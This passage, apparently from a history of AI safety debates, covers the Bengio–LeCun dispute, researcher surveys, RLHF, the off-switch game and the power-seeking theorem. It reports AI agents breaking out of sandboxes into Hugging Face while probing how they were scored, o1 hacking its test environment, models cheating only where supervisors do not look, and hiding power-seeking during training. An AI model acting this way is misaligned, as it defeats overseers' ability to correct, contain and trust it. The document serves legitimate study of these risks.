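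Bengio therefore proposed "Scientist AI", which Fortune (2026) described as a system that exists to understand the world, makes predictions and has no goals of its own. In February 2026, after Bengio had presented the idea at an AI summit in Delhi, LeCun objected in a post that *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces in full. "I completely disagree with the whole premise," he wrote, arguing that no system could do anything useful without an objective. He agreed with Bengio that language models are unsafe, but he said this was because they have no objectives and only imitate the people who wrote their training text. He wanted AI built so that it can only pursue the goals people give it, within guardrails.

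The post contains no insults, and the positions in it are the reverse of what one might expect. LeCun, who had called Russell's worry relevant only in a "fantasy world", now recommended machines that pursue explicit objectives, as Russell's coffee robot does. Bengio did not want to use such machines as the foundation.

Some of the disagreement is about the word "objective". LeCun meant a goal that a system uses when it chooses what to do, not the loss that training reduces, and he denied that language models have such a goal. More than a billion people use AI, mostly in the form of language models. If these models have no objectives, a system without an objective can still be useful, at least when a person supplies the purpose.

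Bengio and LeCun had presented their designs at the same workshop in Montreal earlier that month. An attendee's notes, *World Modeling Workshop 2026* (2026), record that Bengio described his predictor as a building block on which engineers could later build agents, with people in control of the agents' goals. LeCun's post left this out, though Bengio was partly responsible. Wiblin had understood the core of the idea to be a system that is not an agent, and Bengio later admitted to him that he could have communicated it better.

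LeCun told the workshop that his guardrails would be safer than those of language models, which users can bypass with the right prompt. His system would predict the consequences of each plan and reject any that broke a rule, and no prompt could switch off the rule. This is an advantage, but the guardrail works only if the rule covers the harm and the system predicts it. For example, a rule against hurting people would not stop the coffee robot from locking the kitchen door.

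Another speaker in Montreal, the roboticist Shuran Song, had encountered a milder version of this problem. When her team gave a simulated robot separate rewards for picking up, lifting and placing an object, the robot never got past picking it up. The comparison is not exact, because Song's robot learned a policy by trial and error whereas LeCun's system would plan, but in both cases the designers have to write down what they want.

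By October LeCun had left Meta and started his own company. Interviewed for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he called effective altruism "super toxic" and Amodei "deluded" and "crazy". He also discussed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He said the agents had done what people asked them to do, but the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed".

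The evaluation group METR had investigated the incident in August and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their evaluation was scored. This makes it doubtful that they were only doing what people had asked. LeCun may still be right that better sandboxes would have prevented the break-in. But in 2019 he argued that people clever enough to build very powerful machines would not be stupid enough to leave out safeguards. He now says a leading AI company built its safeguards horribly, which is much closer to what Russell told him then.

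## What interviews and surveys of AI researchers show

Most machine learning researchers took no part in the public disputes, but since 2016 several projects have asked ordinary conference authors directly about the agency arguments. Usually, more than half agreed with the argument put to them, though far fewer treated it as urgent.

### Gates's 97 interviews

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, interviewed 97 AI researchers over Zoom. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, 92 of them were chosen at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and the other five came from recommendations. Gates (2022) explained in a talk that June that the invitation did not mention risk, to avoid attracting mainly people who were already worried. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and in it Gates presented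 an argument, asked for a reaction and often argued back.

Gates put two arguments to the researchers. The alignment argument was that "highly intelligent systems will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended them to", and that this is dangerous. The instrumental argument was that such systems will have a reason to stop people from switching them off or getting in the way of their goals. Gates illustrated both with an AI that runs a company. It needs people's approval for its plans, so it writes them a one-page memo that omits some information.

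| | Alignment argument | Instrumental argument |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who responded | 95 | 91 |
| Called it valid at some point | 55 | 55 |
| Called it invalid at some point | 58 | 51 |

At least 18 people both agreed with the alignment argument and called it invalid at some point, and at least 15 did the same with the instrumental argument. Gates's team counted anyone who ever agreed as agreeing, which gives 58% for the alignment argument and 60% for the instrumental argument. Excluding from that count everyone who ever called the argument invalid lowers the figures to at most 39% and 44%. Agreement in the team's final count was slightly higher for the instrumental argument, although in the June talk Gates had the impression that researchers were much less willing to accept it.

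Of the researchers, 76% had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Yet more than half of those who accepted the alignment argument (30 of 55) had never heard of AI alignment.

In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates (2022) released 11 of the interviews early. One reader concluded from them that many AI researchers knew the arguments well and had nuanced views. Gates replied that this was true of the five people chosen individually, but that most of the conference authors had not thought much about AI more than 50 years ahead.

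Five or six months later, Gates's team emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Of these, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said they had done something new at work because of it. A lasting effect did not necessarily mean agreement, since people who had not accepted the alignment argument reported one more often (about 60%) than those who had (45%).

Gates believed in the danger and argued that it was real, so some interviewees may have agreed out of politeness. One person did most of the sorting of answers into categories, and nobody checked all of it. The results also depend on how the team grouped people. About 65% of deep learning researchers accepted the alignment argument when the team identified them from their online profiles, but only 45% did when it used their own descriptions of their work.

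Agreement seldom led to an interest in working on the problem. Of the 55 people who gave an answer, 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of those 13 said they would first need to learn more about the problem, or to have a more specific research question or some incentive. Some of those who were not interested said they would need to see examples of the danger in current systems, as one would expect from people trained to judge ideas by experiment.

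### "They won't be designed this way"

Researchers who rejected the instrumental argument most often said that nobody would design a loss function that caused the problem, or that people or other AI systems would monitor the system. Gates summarised two of the replies as "reward functions don't work this way" and "they won't be designed this way in future".

These two replies sound alike but rest on opposite assumptions. Someone who expects designers to choose a better loss function seems to assume that the system will pursue whatever that function measures. Someone who says reward functions don't work this way may be denying, as Turner did in the same year, that the system pursues its reward at all.

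Both replies are about training, but the claim they respond to is about a finished agent that already has a goal and can foresee being switched off. A good loss function solves the problem only if training on it reliably produces a system that will not resist shutdown. In CoinRun, the reward was exactly what the designers wanted, but the agent still learned to run past the coin.

Gates's own example encouraged the confusion, because the AI in it treats its loss function as its goal. A researcher who heard this had good reason to reply that engineers would write a different loss function.

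The reply also has some force. Suppose that leaving an awkward fact out of the memo earns the AI 1 extra point of reward, and that its designers subtract 10 points whenever a reviewer catches an omission. If reviewers catch a share *p* of omissions, the average gain from leaving the fact out is

1 − 10*p*

The AI loses 1 point on average when *p* is 20%, so training discourages omissions. When *p* is 5%, it gains half a point on average, so training encourages them. Raising the penalty to 100 points lowers the break-even value of *p* from 10% to 1%.

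The designers can therefore do a lot by changing the reward, but they can penalise only what reviewers catch. If the AI gets better at hiding omissions, *p* falls and the same penalty may no longer be enough, so the reply about loss functions depends on the reply about oversight. A sceptic can still object that nobody has shown training would produce an AI that plans to stay switched on. Gates agreed in 2022 that the systems of the time did not do this.

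### Tools and agents in Field's survey

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience of machine learning, mostly academics. Field used a language model to extract objections from 42 of Gates's interviews, then turned the nine main ones into statements that respondents rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

The answers formed two clusters. In the first, which Field called "AI as a controllable tool", people who expected future AIs to be tools without goals also tended to think that the risks were overstated and that we could always turn AIs off. In the second, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", people who believed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control also tended to believe that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The table gives average ratings for four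 of the statements.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Drives for self-preservation will emerge | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always turn AIs off | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

Safety researchers and academics differed by about half a point or less on the two statements about goals and drives, but by more than 1.6 points on both the off switch and whether the risks are overstated. They seem to disagree less about whether advanced AIs will have goals than about whether people could control them if they did, although the names of the clusters suggest a dispute about whether AI will be an agent.

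This comparison is shaky because safety researchers made up only 9.3% of the sample, or about ten people. Their average ratings are all multiples of one-seventh, so probably only seven of them rated these statements. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey and may have read the same material. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed replied, and those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

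Some of the written comments were about different kinds of AI. One respondent objected that large language models (LLMs) "are non-agential and have no intrinsic motivations or objectives". Another thought the biggest misconception was that people who warn of catastrophe are "talking exclusively about LLMs". Both could be right, since a warning about future agents can be correct even if current LLMs have no goals.

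### Unfamiliar terms on both sides

Field also asked how well people knew eight technical terms. The possible answers were "never heard of it", "heard of it", "know a little", "know a fair amount" and "know it well". A table in the paper shows that 63% chose one of the first two answers for instrumental convergence. Another 21% chose one of the last two, which leaves about 16% who knew a little. At least 37% had therefore heard of the term. The abstract reports that only 21% "had heard of" it, which understates how familiar people were with it.

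Safety researchers knew the safety terms better than other respondents did but were slightly less familiar with machine learning terms, especially harder ones such as Markov random fields, which represent dependencies among many variables. Other respondents also had gaps in their knowledge of machine learning terms. Of the whole sample, 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, although nearly everyone who trains a model uses some form of it.

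Researchers may accept the idea behind instrumental convergence without knowing the term. About half of Field's respondents (51%) agreed that drives for self-preservation would emerge in advanced AIs, more than twice the share who knew the term well or fairly well.

Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with safety research rather than disagreement with it. Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight" well or fairly well, 15% thought we could always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. But most of the correlations were weak. For example, familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that the risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation.

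A correlation also cannot show that ignorance causes scepticism. People who are already worried have more reason to read about AI risk, and sceptics may stop reading because they find the first few arguments weak. The safety researchers could account for part of the pattern, since only about 23 people knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and up to ten of them could have been safety researchers.

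Field's survey included a better test of cause and effect. Field randomly assigned each person one of four short texts, including an excerpt from Russell on alignment and a *WIRED* article that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to show that the reading had any effect. With only a few minutes of reading and about 20 people per text, the test could have detected only a large change.

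### Russell's argument in the AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, has run much larger surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. It asked almost the same questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In one set of questions, respondents read a summary of Russell's argument that, with advanced AI, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", and then say whether the argument points to an important problem.

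In 2016, 70% of the AI researchers surveyed considered it at least a moderately important problem, according to figures Scott Alexander reported on his blog Slate Star Codex. That total includes 31% who called it moderately important, 34% who called it very important, and 5% who ranked it among the most important problems in the field. Another 19% said it was not an important problem, and 11% said it was not a real one.

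By 2023 the argument had gained support. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that 41% of respondents called the problem very important and 13% put it among the most important in the field. The combined share had risen from 39% to 54% in seven years.

Researchers were much less inclined to work on the problem. In 2016, 63% thought it was less valuable to work on than other problems in AI, and only about 8% thought it was more valuable. In 2023, most thought it was harder than other problems, but still not generally more valuable to work on. Alexander, who disclosed that Grace was his girlfriend, compared such researchers to people who agree they should give their spare money to charity and then keep it. A more charitable explanation is that many agreed with Ng that the problem was real but too distant to work on usefully.

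Accepting Russell's argument also did not commit them to the rest of the agency view. They could believe that a powerful AI might do what we ask instead of what we want without believing that it would try to take control. In 2023, AI Impacts asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each of 11 traits in 2043. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait that the typical respondent considered less likely than not.

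The surveys also give a reason to doubt that unfamiliarity explains scepticism. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace reports that in 2023 the median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median was the same among those who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Medians can hide differences, especially when people choose round numbers, but these don't suggest that unfamiliarity made researchers confident that AI was safe.

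Nevertheless, 55% of researchers surveyed in 2023 attributed concerns about future risks from AI largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents may have been thinking of the general public's concerns. Field's explanation reverses the respondents' explanation, so each side can attribute the other's view to unfamiliarity with a subject.

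The fourth survey took place in December 2024, and its results came out in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives a median estimate of 10% for the chance of extinction or a similar loss of human power, twice the 2023 figure. About 10% of those invited replied, compared with 15% in 2023. The organisers think researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used to find people to invite.

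### Whether plainer wording wins agreement

Alexander described Russell's argument as basically Bostrom and Yudkowsky's, put in a "very normal-sounding and non-threatening way". In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, 70% said it pointed to at least a moderately important problem, while 58% accepted Gates's alignment argument at some point. But the two studies differed in what they asked as well as in how they worded the argument. Gates asked whether an argument about danger was valid, while AI Impacts asked only whether an argument pointed to an important problem, which is easier to accept.

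The wording of a question can change people's answers. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others when machines could do so for every occupation. Although the two questions describe nearly the same thing, respondents expected an even chance of this by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

The same survey randomly assigned researchers to different questions about extinction. Among those asked about AI advances in general causing extinction or a similar loss of human power, 47% gave it at least a 10% chance. Among those whose question specified that people would be unable to control the AI, 51% did. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. The 4-point difference may be due to chance, but mentioning loss of control, a main fear of the agency view, did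 not lower the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance.

Researchers can even agree less with a concrete description than with an abstract argument. In 2016, about 40% of researchers thought it more likely than not that the argument for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up its own improvement, was broadly correct. But their median estimate of the chance that AI would go from human level to far beyond it within two years was 10%. Alexander wondered whether they thought the argument was sound but didn't expect the event, or didn't know what "intelligence explosion" meant.

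None of these surveys gave Bostrom's version of an argument to one group and Russell's to a comparable group, so they cannot show how much the plainer wording helped. Field's respondents found Russell's excerpt the most convincing of the four texts, but their beliefs changed little after reading it.

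## Attempts to restate the agency arguments in machine learning terms

The AI Impacts surveys put Russell's argument in plain English. From 2016 onwards, several researchers took on the harder task of turning the agency arguments into technical problems that they could study with experiments or proofs. They had to leave out parts of the arguments, because an engineer in 2016 could test whether a robot breaks a vase but had no robot that could plan to prevent its own shutdown.

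### The cleaning robot of 2016

Dario Amodei wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with five colleagues from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The paper argues that discussions of superintelligent agents with the wrong objective tend to become speculative and imprecise, and that researchers can study accidents without invoking such agents. Its main example is an office-cleaning robot. Most of its five problems resemble older worries from the agency side.

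| Problem | What the cleaning robot might do | Older agency concern |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room | An AI told to make paperclips uses up the planet, since nothing else counts |
| Reward hacking | Cover a mess with something it cannot see through | Yudkowsky's AI fills the galaxy with tiny smiley faces |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a lost phone because nobody has time to check every item | People cannot judge the plans of a mind far more capable than theirs |
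| Safe exploration | Try out a wet mop on an electrical socket | No close equivalent |
| Distribution shift | Use habits from the office on a factory floor | The tank detector learns to recognise cloudy weather |

Safe exploration has no close equivalent in Yudkowsky and Bostrom's work because they mostly wrote about agents that already understood the world. A system that learns by trial and error has to make mistakes, and a few of them may be irreversible.

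Precise definitions exposed difficulties that the informal arguments had hidden. To prevent side effects, for example, an engineer might penalise a robot for having too much *empowerment*, a measure of how much information an agent's choices could pass on to the future state of the world. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that a button that cuts off the electricity to a million homes adds only one bit by this measure, since the robot either presses it or does not. But if the robot chooses among eight movements every second and somebody writes them all down, each choice adds three bits, and a minute of harmless note-taking adds 180. The penalty would therefore discourage the robot from having its movements recorded much more than from causing a blackout.

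Omohundro and Bostrom also thought a capable agent would have reasons to stop people from correcting it. *Concrete Problems* mentioned that an agent might tamper with its own reward signal, but a researcher could make progress on all five of its problems without believing that any machine would ever resist shutdown. The cleaning robot, for example, hides a mess because its reward depends on how much mess it can see, and it can do so without knowing that anyone might change the reward.

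### Christiano's "prosaic" AI

Paul Christiano, one of Amodei's co-authors, had also written papers on agent foundations. In a November 2016 post, he proposed that alignment researchers should prepare for "prosaic" AGI, which people might build without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. *Prosaic AI alignment* (Morgan S, 2026) reprints the opening of the post, in which Christiano said that nobody would know how to align such a system and that building it would not necessarily teach anyone how. Morgan S considers the post one of the founding texts of empirical safety research, though many who adopted its approach have forgotten its arguments.

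Christiano disagreed with two groups. One thought useful alignment work had to wait until people knew what powerful AI would look like. The other, which included researchers at MIRI, thought aligning AI built with existing methods was probably infeasible. Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, describes both groups in *What just happened?*, a 2026 series of posts on the history of the field. Ngo thinks events have supported Christiano's forecast, because AI has come much closer to human abilities without any fundamental discovery about intelligence.

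In his proposal, Christiano kept the agency view's claim that a capable system would, by default, have goals other than the ones people wanted. But he replaced the unknown future machine with a neural network and a training procedure, so researchers could start looking for solutions at once.

### Learning from human preferences

In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei and Legg, published a method for teaching a system a task that nobody can define in code. It works as follows:

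1. The system acts in its environment, more or less at random to begin with.
2. A person watches two short video clips of its behaviour and picks the better one.
3. A second neural network, the *reward model*, learns to score behaviour so that the clips people prefer get higher totals.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the system's policy to raise the score that the reward model predicts. The new behaviour supplies new clips, and the cycle repeats.

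The reward model uses the total scores of two clips to predict which one a person will pick, with the same formula that Brown and Young later used for their maze agents. If clip A totals 3 and clip B totals 1, the model predicts an 88% chance that the person will pick A. If the person picks B, training lowers A's score and raises B's.

A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, without anyone having to write a formula for a backflip. This supports Garfinkel's objection that machines can learn things too subtle for anyone to specify.

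The person had to keep answering questions as the system improved. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies. The researchers had trained the reward model on clips of early play and were now using it to evaluate a different kind of play, another case of distribution shift.

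People can also misjudge the clips. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a 2017 experiment in which a simulated claw was supposed to grab a ball but learned to hover between the ball and the camera, which looked like grabbing to the people judging it. Yudkowsky had made a similar objection to Hibbard's plan for machines that learn values from happy faces. A system trained on people's approval learns to produce whatever gets approval, which can differ from what they wanted. Unlike Yudkowsky, the researchers in 2017 could observe the failure and try to fix it, in this case by improving the view.

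### How "alignment" became a product feature

OpenAI later applied the method, now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to language models. This work led to InstructGPT, which OpenAI presented in January 2022 in "Aligning language models to follow instructions". Human evaluators preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

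A company could now measure alignment by asking people which answers they liked, and it had a commercial reason to improve the score. Machine learning researchers could work on the problem without having read Bostrom. But the measure covered only what the raters could see, so a model aligned with human values and a model that had learned what pleases raters could both score well.

Christiano had meant human feedback to be part of a larger plan for supervising systems that know more than their supervisors. He proposed *iterated amplification*, in which a person answers a hard question by dividing it among several copies of an AI. Engineers then train a new AI to imitate the whole team, and the person uses copies of the new AI to answer harder questions. Yudkowsky objected that this hides the difficult part in the interactions between the copies. According to *What just happened?*, the engineering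 work on human feedback soon lost its connection to proposals like this one and became hard to distinguish from work aimed only at making AI more capable.

Ngo also blames RLHF for helping to make ChatGPT a success and so speeding up the race between AI companies. Christiano has answered that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. Ngo replies with the InstructGPT comparison, in which GPT-3 did worse than a model with a hundredth as many parameters. That result shows that some form of further training matters a great deal for usefulness, but settling the disagreement would require knowing how much of the gain came from RLHF and how much from the example answers also used to train InstructGPT.

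### The off-switch game

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues at Berkeley took up the shutdown problem in 2016. Soares and colleagues had found that assigning almost any fixed value to shutdown gave an agent a reason to manipulate its operators. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoided choosing a number by making the human's preferences the robot's only objective and leaving the robot uncertain about exactly what those preferences are.

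In their *off-switch game*, a robot has a plan whose value to the human is *U*. The robot can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it continue or switches it off. A human who knows *U* and chooses sensibly will allow the plan only if *U* is above zero, so

value of waiting = E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

The right-hand side is the best the robot can do without asking. Waiting is therefore never worse, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could turn out either well or badly.

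Suppose a robot is about to clear some papers off a desk. It assigns a 75% chance to the papers being rubbish, in which case clearing them is worth 4, and a 25% chance to somebody needing them, in which case clearing them is worth −8.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Clear the desk at once | 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 8 = 1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Announce the plan and wait | 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 0 = **3** |

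The robot does best by leaving its off switch alone, because the human will press it only if the papers matter. A press gives this robot useful information about its own goal, whereas for Omohundro's chess robot it would only be an obstacle.

The result depends on the robot being unsure. A robot that is certain the papers are rubbish expects 4 whether it waits or not, so if waiting has any disadvantage, it will clear the desk without asking. The result also depends on the human's judgement. If the human makes the wrong choice a fraction *e* of the time, the value of waiting falls to 3 − 5*e*, which is still better than clearing the desk at once if *e* is below 40%. But if the robot becomes 99% sure that the papers are rubbish, it will wait only for a human who is wrong less than about 2% of the time.

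A robot that learns about people may therefore become less willing to defer to them. This is harmless if the robot has learned the right things, but Ryan Carey, a safety researcher, showed that it can go wrong if the designers gave the robot a mistaken model of what people might value. If the model leaves out the possibility that anyone cares about old papers, the robot will treat every press of the switch as a human error. Soares and colleagues had described much the same problem in their agent that learns about human satisfaction.

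Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned an agency problem into a precise game that AI researchers could study, but they did not explain how to train the robot in it. The game assumes that the robot's objective is already to satisfy the human's preferences and that it assigns sensible probabilities to what those preferences are. The 2017 preference method instead estimates what people want and trains a policy as if the estimate were correct, so the policy has no particular incentive to wait for permission.

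### The power-seeking theorem

A small example shows the main idea of Alexander Turner and colleagues' 2021 theorem on instrumental convergence. A robot must choose between two doors. The left door leads to one room, where the robot stays for good. The right door leads to a hall with three rooms, and the robot can pick any of them to stay in for good. The four rooms' rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution.

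The best policy is to go to the room with the highest reward. Each room is equally likely to have it, and three quarters of the rooms are behind the right-hand door, so that door is optimal three times in four. It is usually the better choice because it leaves more options open, even though nothing in the rewards favours it.

The argument does not need random draws. Any four different numbers, such as 1, 2, 3 and 10, can be assigned to the rooms in 24 ways, and in 18 of these the largest is behind the right door. Turner and colleagues proved a general result of this kind. If one part of an environment contains a copy of the options in another part, plus some more, then at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the larger part as favour the smaller one.

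They also defined *power* as the average value an agent could obtain from a position across many possible reward functions. If the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the single room is worth 0.5 on average and the best of three rooms is worth 0.75, so the hall gives the robot more power. Shutdown resembles the single room, since a machine that has been switched off usually stays in one state, while a running machine can reach many others. Avoiding shutdown is therefore optimal for most reward functions if the agent cares enough about the distant future.

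Omohundro and Bostrom had argued for instrumental convergence in words. Turner's theorem stated the conditions, and anyone could check the proof, but the formal version was harder to follow. One LessWrong reader, who thought instrumental convergence was a very simple idea, spent hours on an early version of the paper and still did not understand it. Turner wrote that most readers had understood the important parts, and that he was rewriting it. He also reported two very positive NeurIPS reviews and a very negative one that pointed out real shortcomings, which he then corrected. He decided not to send the argument to LeCun until it had passed peer review.

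### Why the theorem says little about trained systems

Designers do not pick rewards at random. If they want a robot to go to the left room when its work is done, they can give that room a reward of 10 and the others a reward of 1, which makes going left the optimal policy. Garfinkel made the same objection about aeroplane windows, and LeCun and Zador made a version of it on Facebook.

The proportion also depends on how the modeller describes the world. Suppose the single room has two lamps, and the modeller counts each on/off combination as a separate state the robot can choose. There are now four final states behind the left door and three behind the right. With independent rewards, the right door is optimal only three times in seven, although the building has not changed. The theorem is correct for any given model, but someone has to justify the model before using it to predict anything.

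The most important objection for machine learning is that training does not produce optimal policies. A robot that always went left in training may keep going left, even if the highest reward is behind a door on the right that it never tried. Turner himself went further in 2022, arguing that a trained system need not pursue its reward. Such a system need not behave like the optimal policy for any reward function its designers wrote down.

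Turner later said that he sometimes fantasised about retracting the 2021 paper, because readers took a result about optimal policies as evidence about real ones. He still defended his 2022 follow-up with Prasad Tadepalli, which drops the assumption of optimality and applies to any decision-making process whose settings can redirect it towards different outcomes. If more of the outcomes involve keeping options open, most settings lead to such outcomes. But the proof does not show which settings training will select.

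In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár of DeepMind considered all the goals that would have led to the same behaviour during training. They proved that, under some simplifying assumptions, an agent with one of these goals would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their proof assumes that the agent has learned a goal and pursues it well. Experiments were still needed to determine whether networks learn goals in that sense.

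### *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*

Ngo and colleagues published the most complete translation of the agency arguments into machine learning terms in August 2022. They complained that most earlier writing about the risk used abstract concepts from older AI research without connecting them to modern machine learning. The few authors who did discuss deep learning did so informally and mostly ignored its literature, so readers could not tell whether the arguments applied to neural networks.

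They therefore assumed that a company trains a large network to predict data, then improves it with RLHF on many kinds of computer-based tasks until it can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They argued that, without substantial efforts to prevent it, this training could give the network three dangerous properties.

The first is reward hacking by a system that understands its own situation. A model rewarded for scientific discoveries might falsify data. Its supervisors can penalise the cheating they notice, but a model that knows how they check its work can learn to cheat only where they will not look. The supervisors then see less cheating but cannot tell whether the model has become more honest or better at hiding its cheating.

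Ngo and colleagues collected evidence for each step. A version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of difficult questions about language models like itself. This shows that the model had the knowledge, but not that it would use it to cheat, and they stressed that they were concerned with systems that do so without prompting. They also cite an artificial life experiment in which self-copying computer programs evolved to recognise when researchers were evaluating them, stop an unwanted behaviour, and resume it afterwards. These programs could not plan, so selection alone can produce behaviour that looks like a treacherous turn.

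The second property is a misaligned goal inside the network. They wrote that a system plans towards an internal goal if it consistently picks actions by predicting whether they will lead to outcomes it favours. This is close to the agency view's definition of an agent, but they applied it to systems an engineer can build. Some systems use one network to predict what will happen next and another to score the predicted results. Improving the first network usually makes such a system better at its task, but it makes the problem worse if the second gives high scores to the wrong results. If a delivery robot's scoring network gives high scores to leaving parcels at the nearest door, a better map will get them to the wrong address faster. Making a system's predictions more accurate, a standard remedy for poor generalisation, could therefore increase the danger.

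The third property is power-seeking. Ngo and colleagues expected it from a system with a far-reaching misaligned goal because of instrumental convergence. Such a system would also have reasons to hide its power-seeking during training and testing.

The paper replaced one broad claim, that a superintelligence would probably have the wrong goals, with several smaller ones that researchers could test separately. It did not prove any of them. The March 2025 revision added an experiment in which more RLHF made language models better at convincing people that false answers were true, and a case in which OpenAI's o1 model hacked its test environment to get information it needed.

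The weakest step is probably the claim that AI systems will develop large-scale goals. A sympathetic critic on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that wanting to be a good father gives a man reasons to earn some money but not to take over the world. Similarly, an AI that runs a supermarket chain might want more shops without wanting to control everything else. Ngo and colleagues reply that companies will want AI systems to pursue ambitious, long-term projects, and that people's own goals grew far beyond anything in their ancestral environment. The human example is suggestive, but it is a single case, and many people never acquired ambitions on that scale.

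### "Too speculative"

Ngo and colleagues submitted the paper to ICML 2023, which rejected it. By one account, the reviewers liked it but the chair overruled them. Ngo's own description is preserved in *Richard Ngo submits rationalist mythology as ICML conference paper*, a post from a forum that exists to mock LessWrong. He said the organisers told him that the paper's main concerns were too "speculative" and that it was "unpublishable" without more "objectively established technical work".

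The forum post's author agreed with the decision, arguing that the paper was neither theoretical nor empirical and that its authors had put old myths about a robot apocalypse into academic language. The remark about myths is an insult, but the rest describes a difficulty fairly, since the paper had no theorem and little new data. Ngo and colleagues had tried to answer this objection in advance with a short defence of what they called pre-formal analysis. They argued that nobody can yet verify what a large network will do, that new abilities can appear with little warning, and that progress might be too fast for researchers to wait until a danger is easy to measure.

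The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another major machine learning conference, accepted the paper for its 2024 meeting. In the meantime, well-known researchers had signed the extinction statement, and the authors had added evidence from newer models. Either might explain the change, but it might also have been luck. When NeurIPS sent some of its 2021 submissions to two separate committees, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

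### Ngo's second thoughts and Wei Dai's reply

The case for translating the agency arguments into machine learning terms is that it made the subject more like a science. Before 2016, people who disagreed about Omohundro's chess robot could only exchange arguments. Afterwards they could count how often an agent missed a coin, check a proof, or point out that a measure of influence gives the wrong answer for a button. Because Turner's theorem stated its assumptions, he could also find out that it did not support the conclusion people drew from it.

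In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, published in February, Ngo (2026) wrote that the main goal of his 2022 paper had been to make alignment concepts understandable to machine learning researchers. He now valued that goal much less and thought that he and many others had made a mistake. An *ontology* here is the set of basic concepts that people use to describe a subject. He described translation as slow and unrewarding, since machine learning researchers raised objections that seemed trivial to alignment researchers, and those who accepted an idea seldom changed the rest of their thinking to fit it.

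He also thinks that translation damaged some of the ideas. One example is the term "goal misgeneralisation", which suggests that there is a correct way to generalise and that the system has missed it, when he thinks the deeper problem is that nobody has defined correct generalisation. The CoinRun experiments partly support him, since "get the coin" and "go right" fitted the original training data equally well, and only the designers' intentions made one of them correct. But the same experiments led to practical findings, such as how much it helps to move the coin in a few levels, so the imperfect term did not prevent useful work.

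Ngo grants that machine learning researchers made alignment researchers more precise and better informed about existing work. He is also unsure about "out-of-context reasoning", a term Owain Evans and others use for a model's ability to apply facts from its training that are not in its prompt. Putting that idea in machine learning terms seems to have helped people run interesting experiments. One commenter on *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* supported Ngo's side by citing OpenAI's work on using weak models to supervise stronger ones. The commenter said this work was an explicit attempt to let machine learning researchers contribute to alignment, and that it had not succeeded.

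In *What just happened?*, Ngo extended this into a criticism of the whole field. He argued that early LessWrong writers had thought unusually clearly about advanced AI, and that alignment researchers lost this clarity as they sought prestige and conformed to machine learning. He blamed funders in particular. By his figures, in 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $3.75 million to MIRI, almost $10 million to groups at universities and $30 million to OpenAI. An Open Philanthropy staff member had justified MIRI's smaller sum partly by noting that few AI researchers supported MIRI's work on agent foundations. Ngo objected that this let people who did not yet take the risk seriously decide which research on it deserved money.

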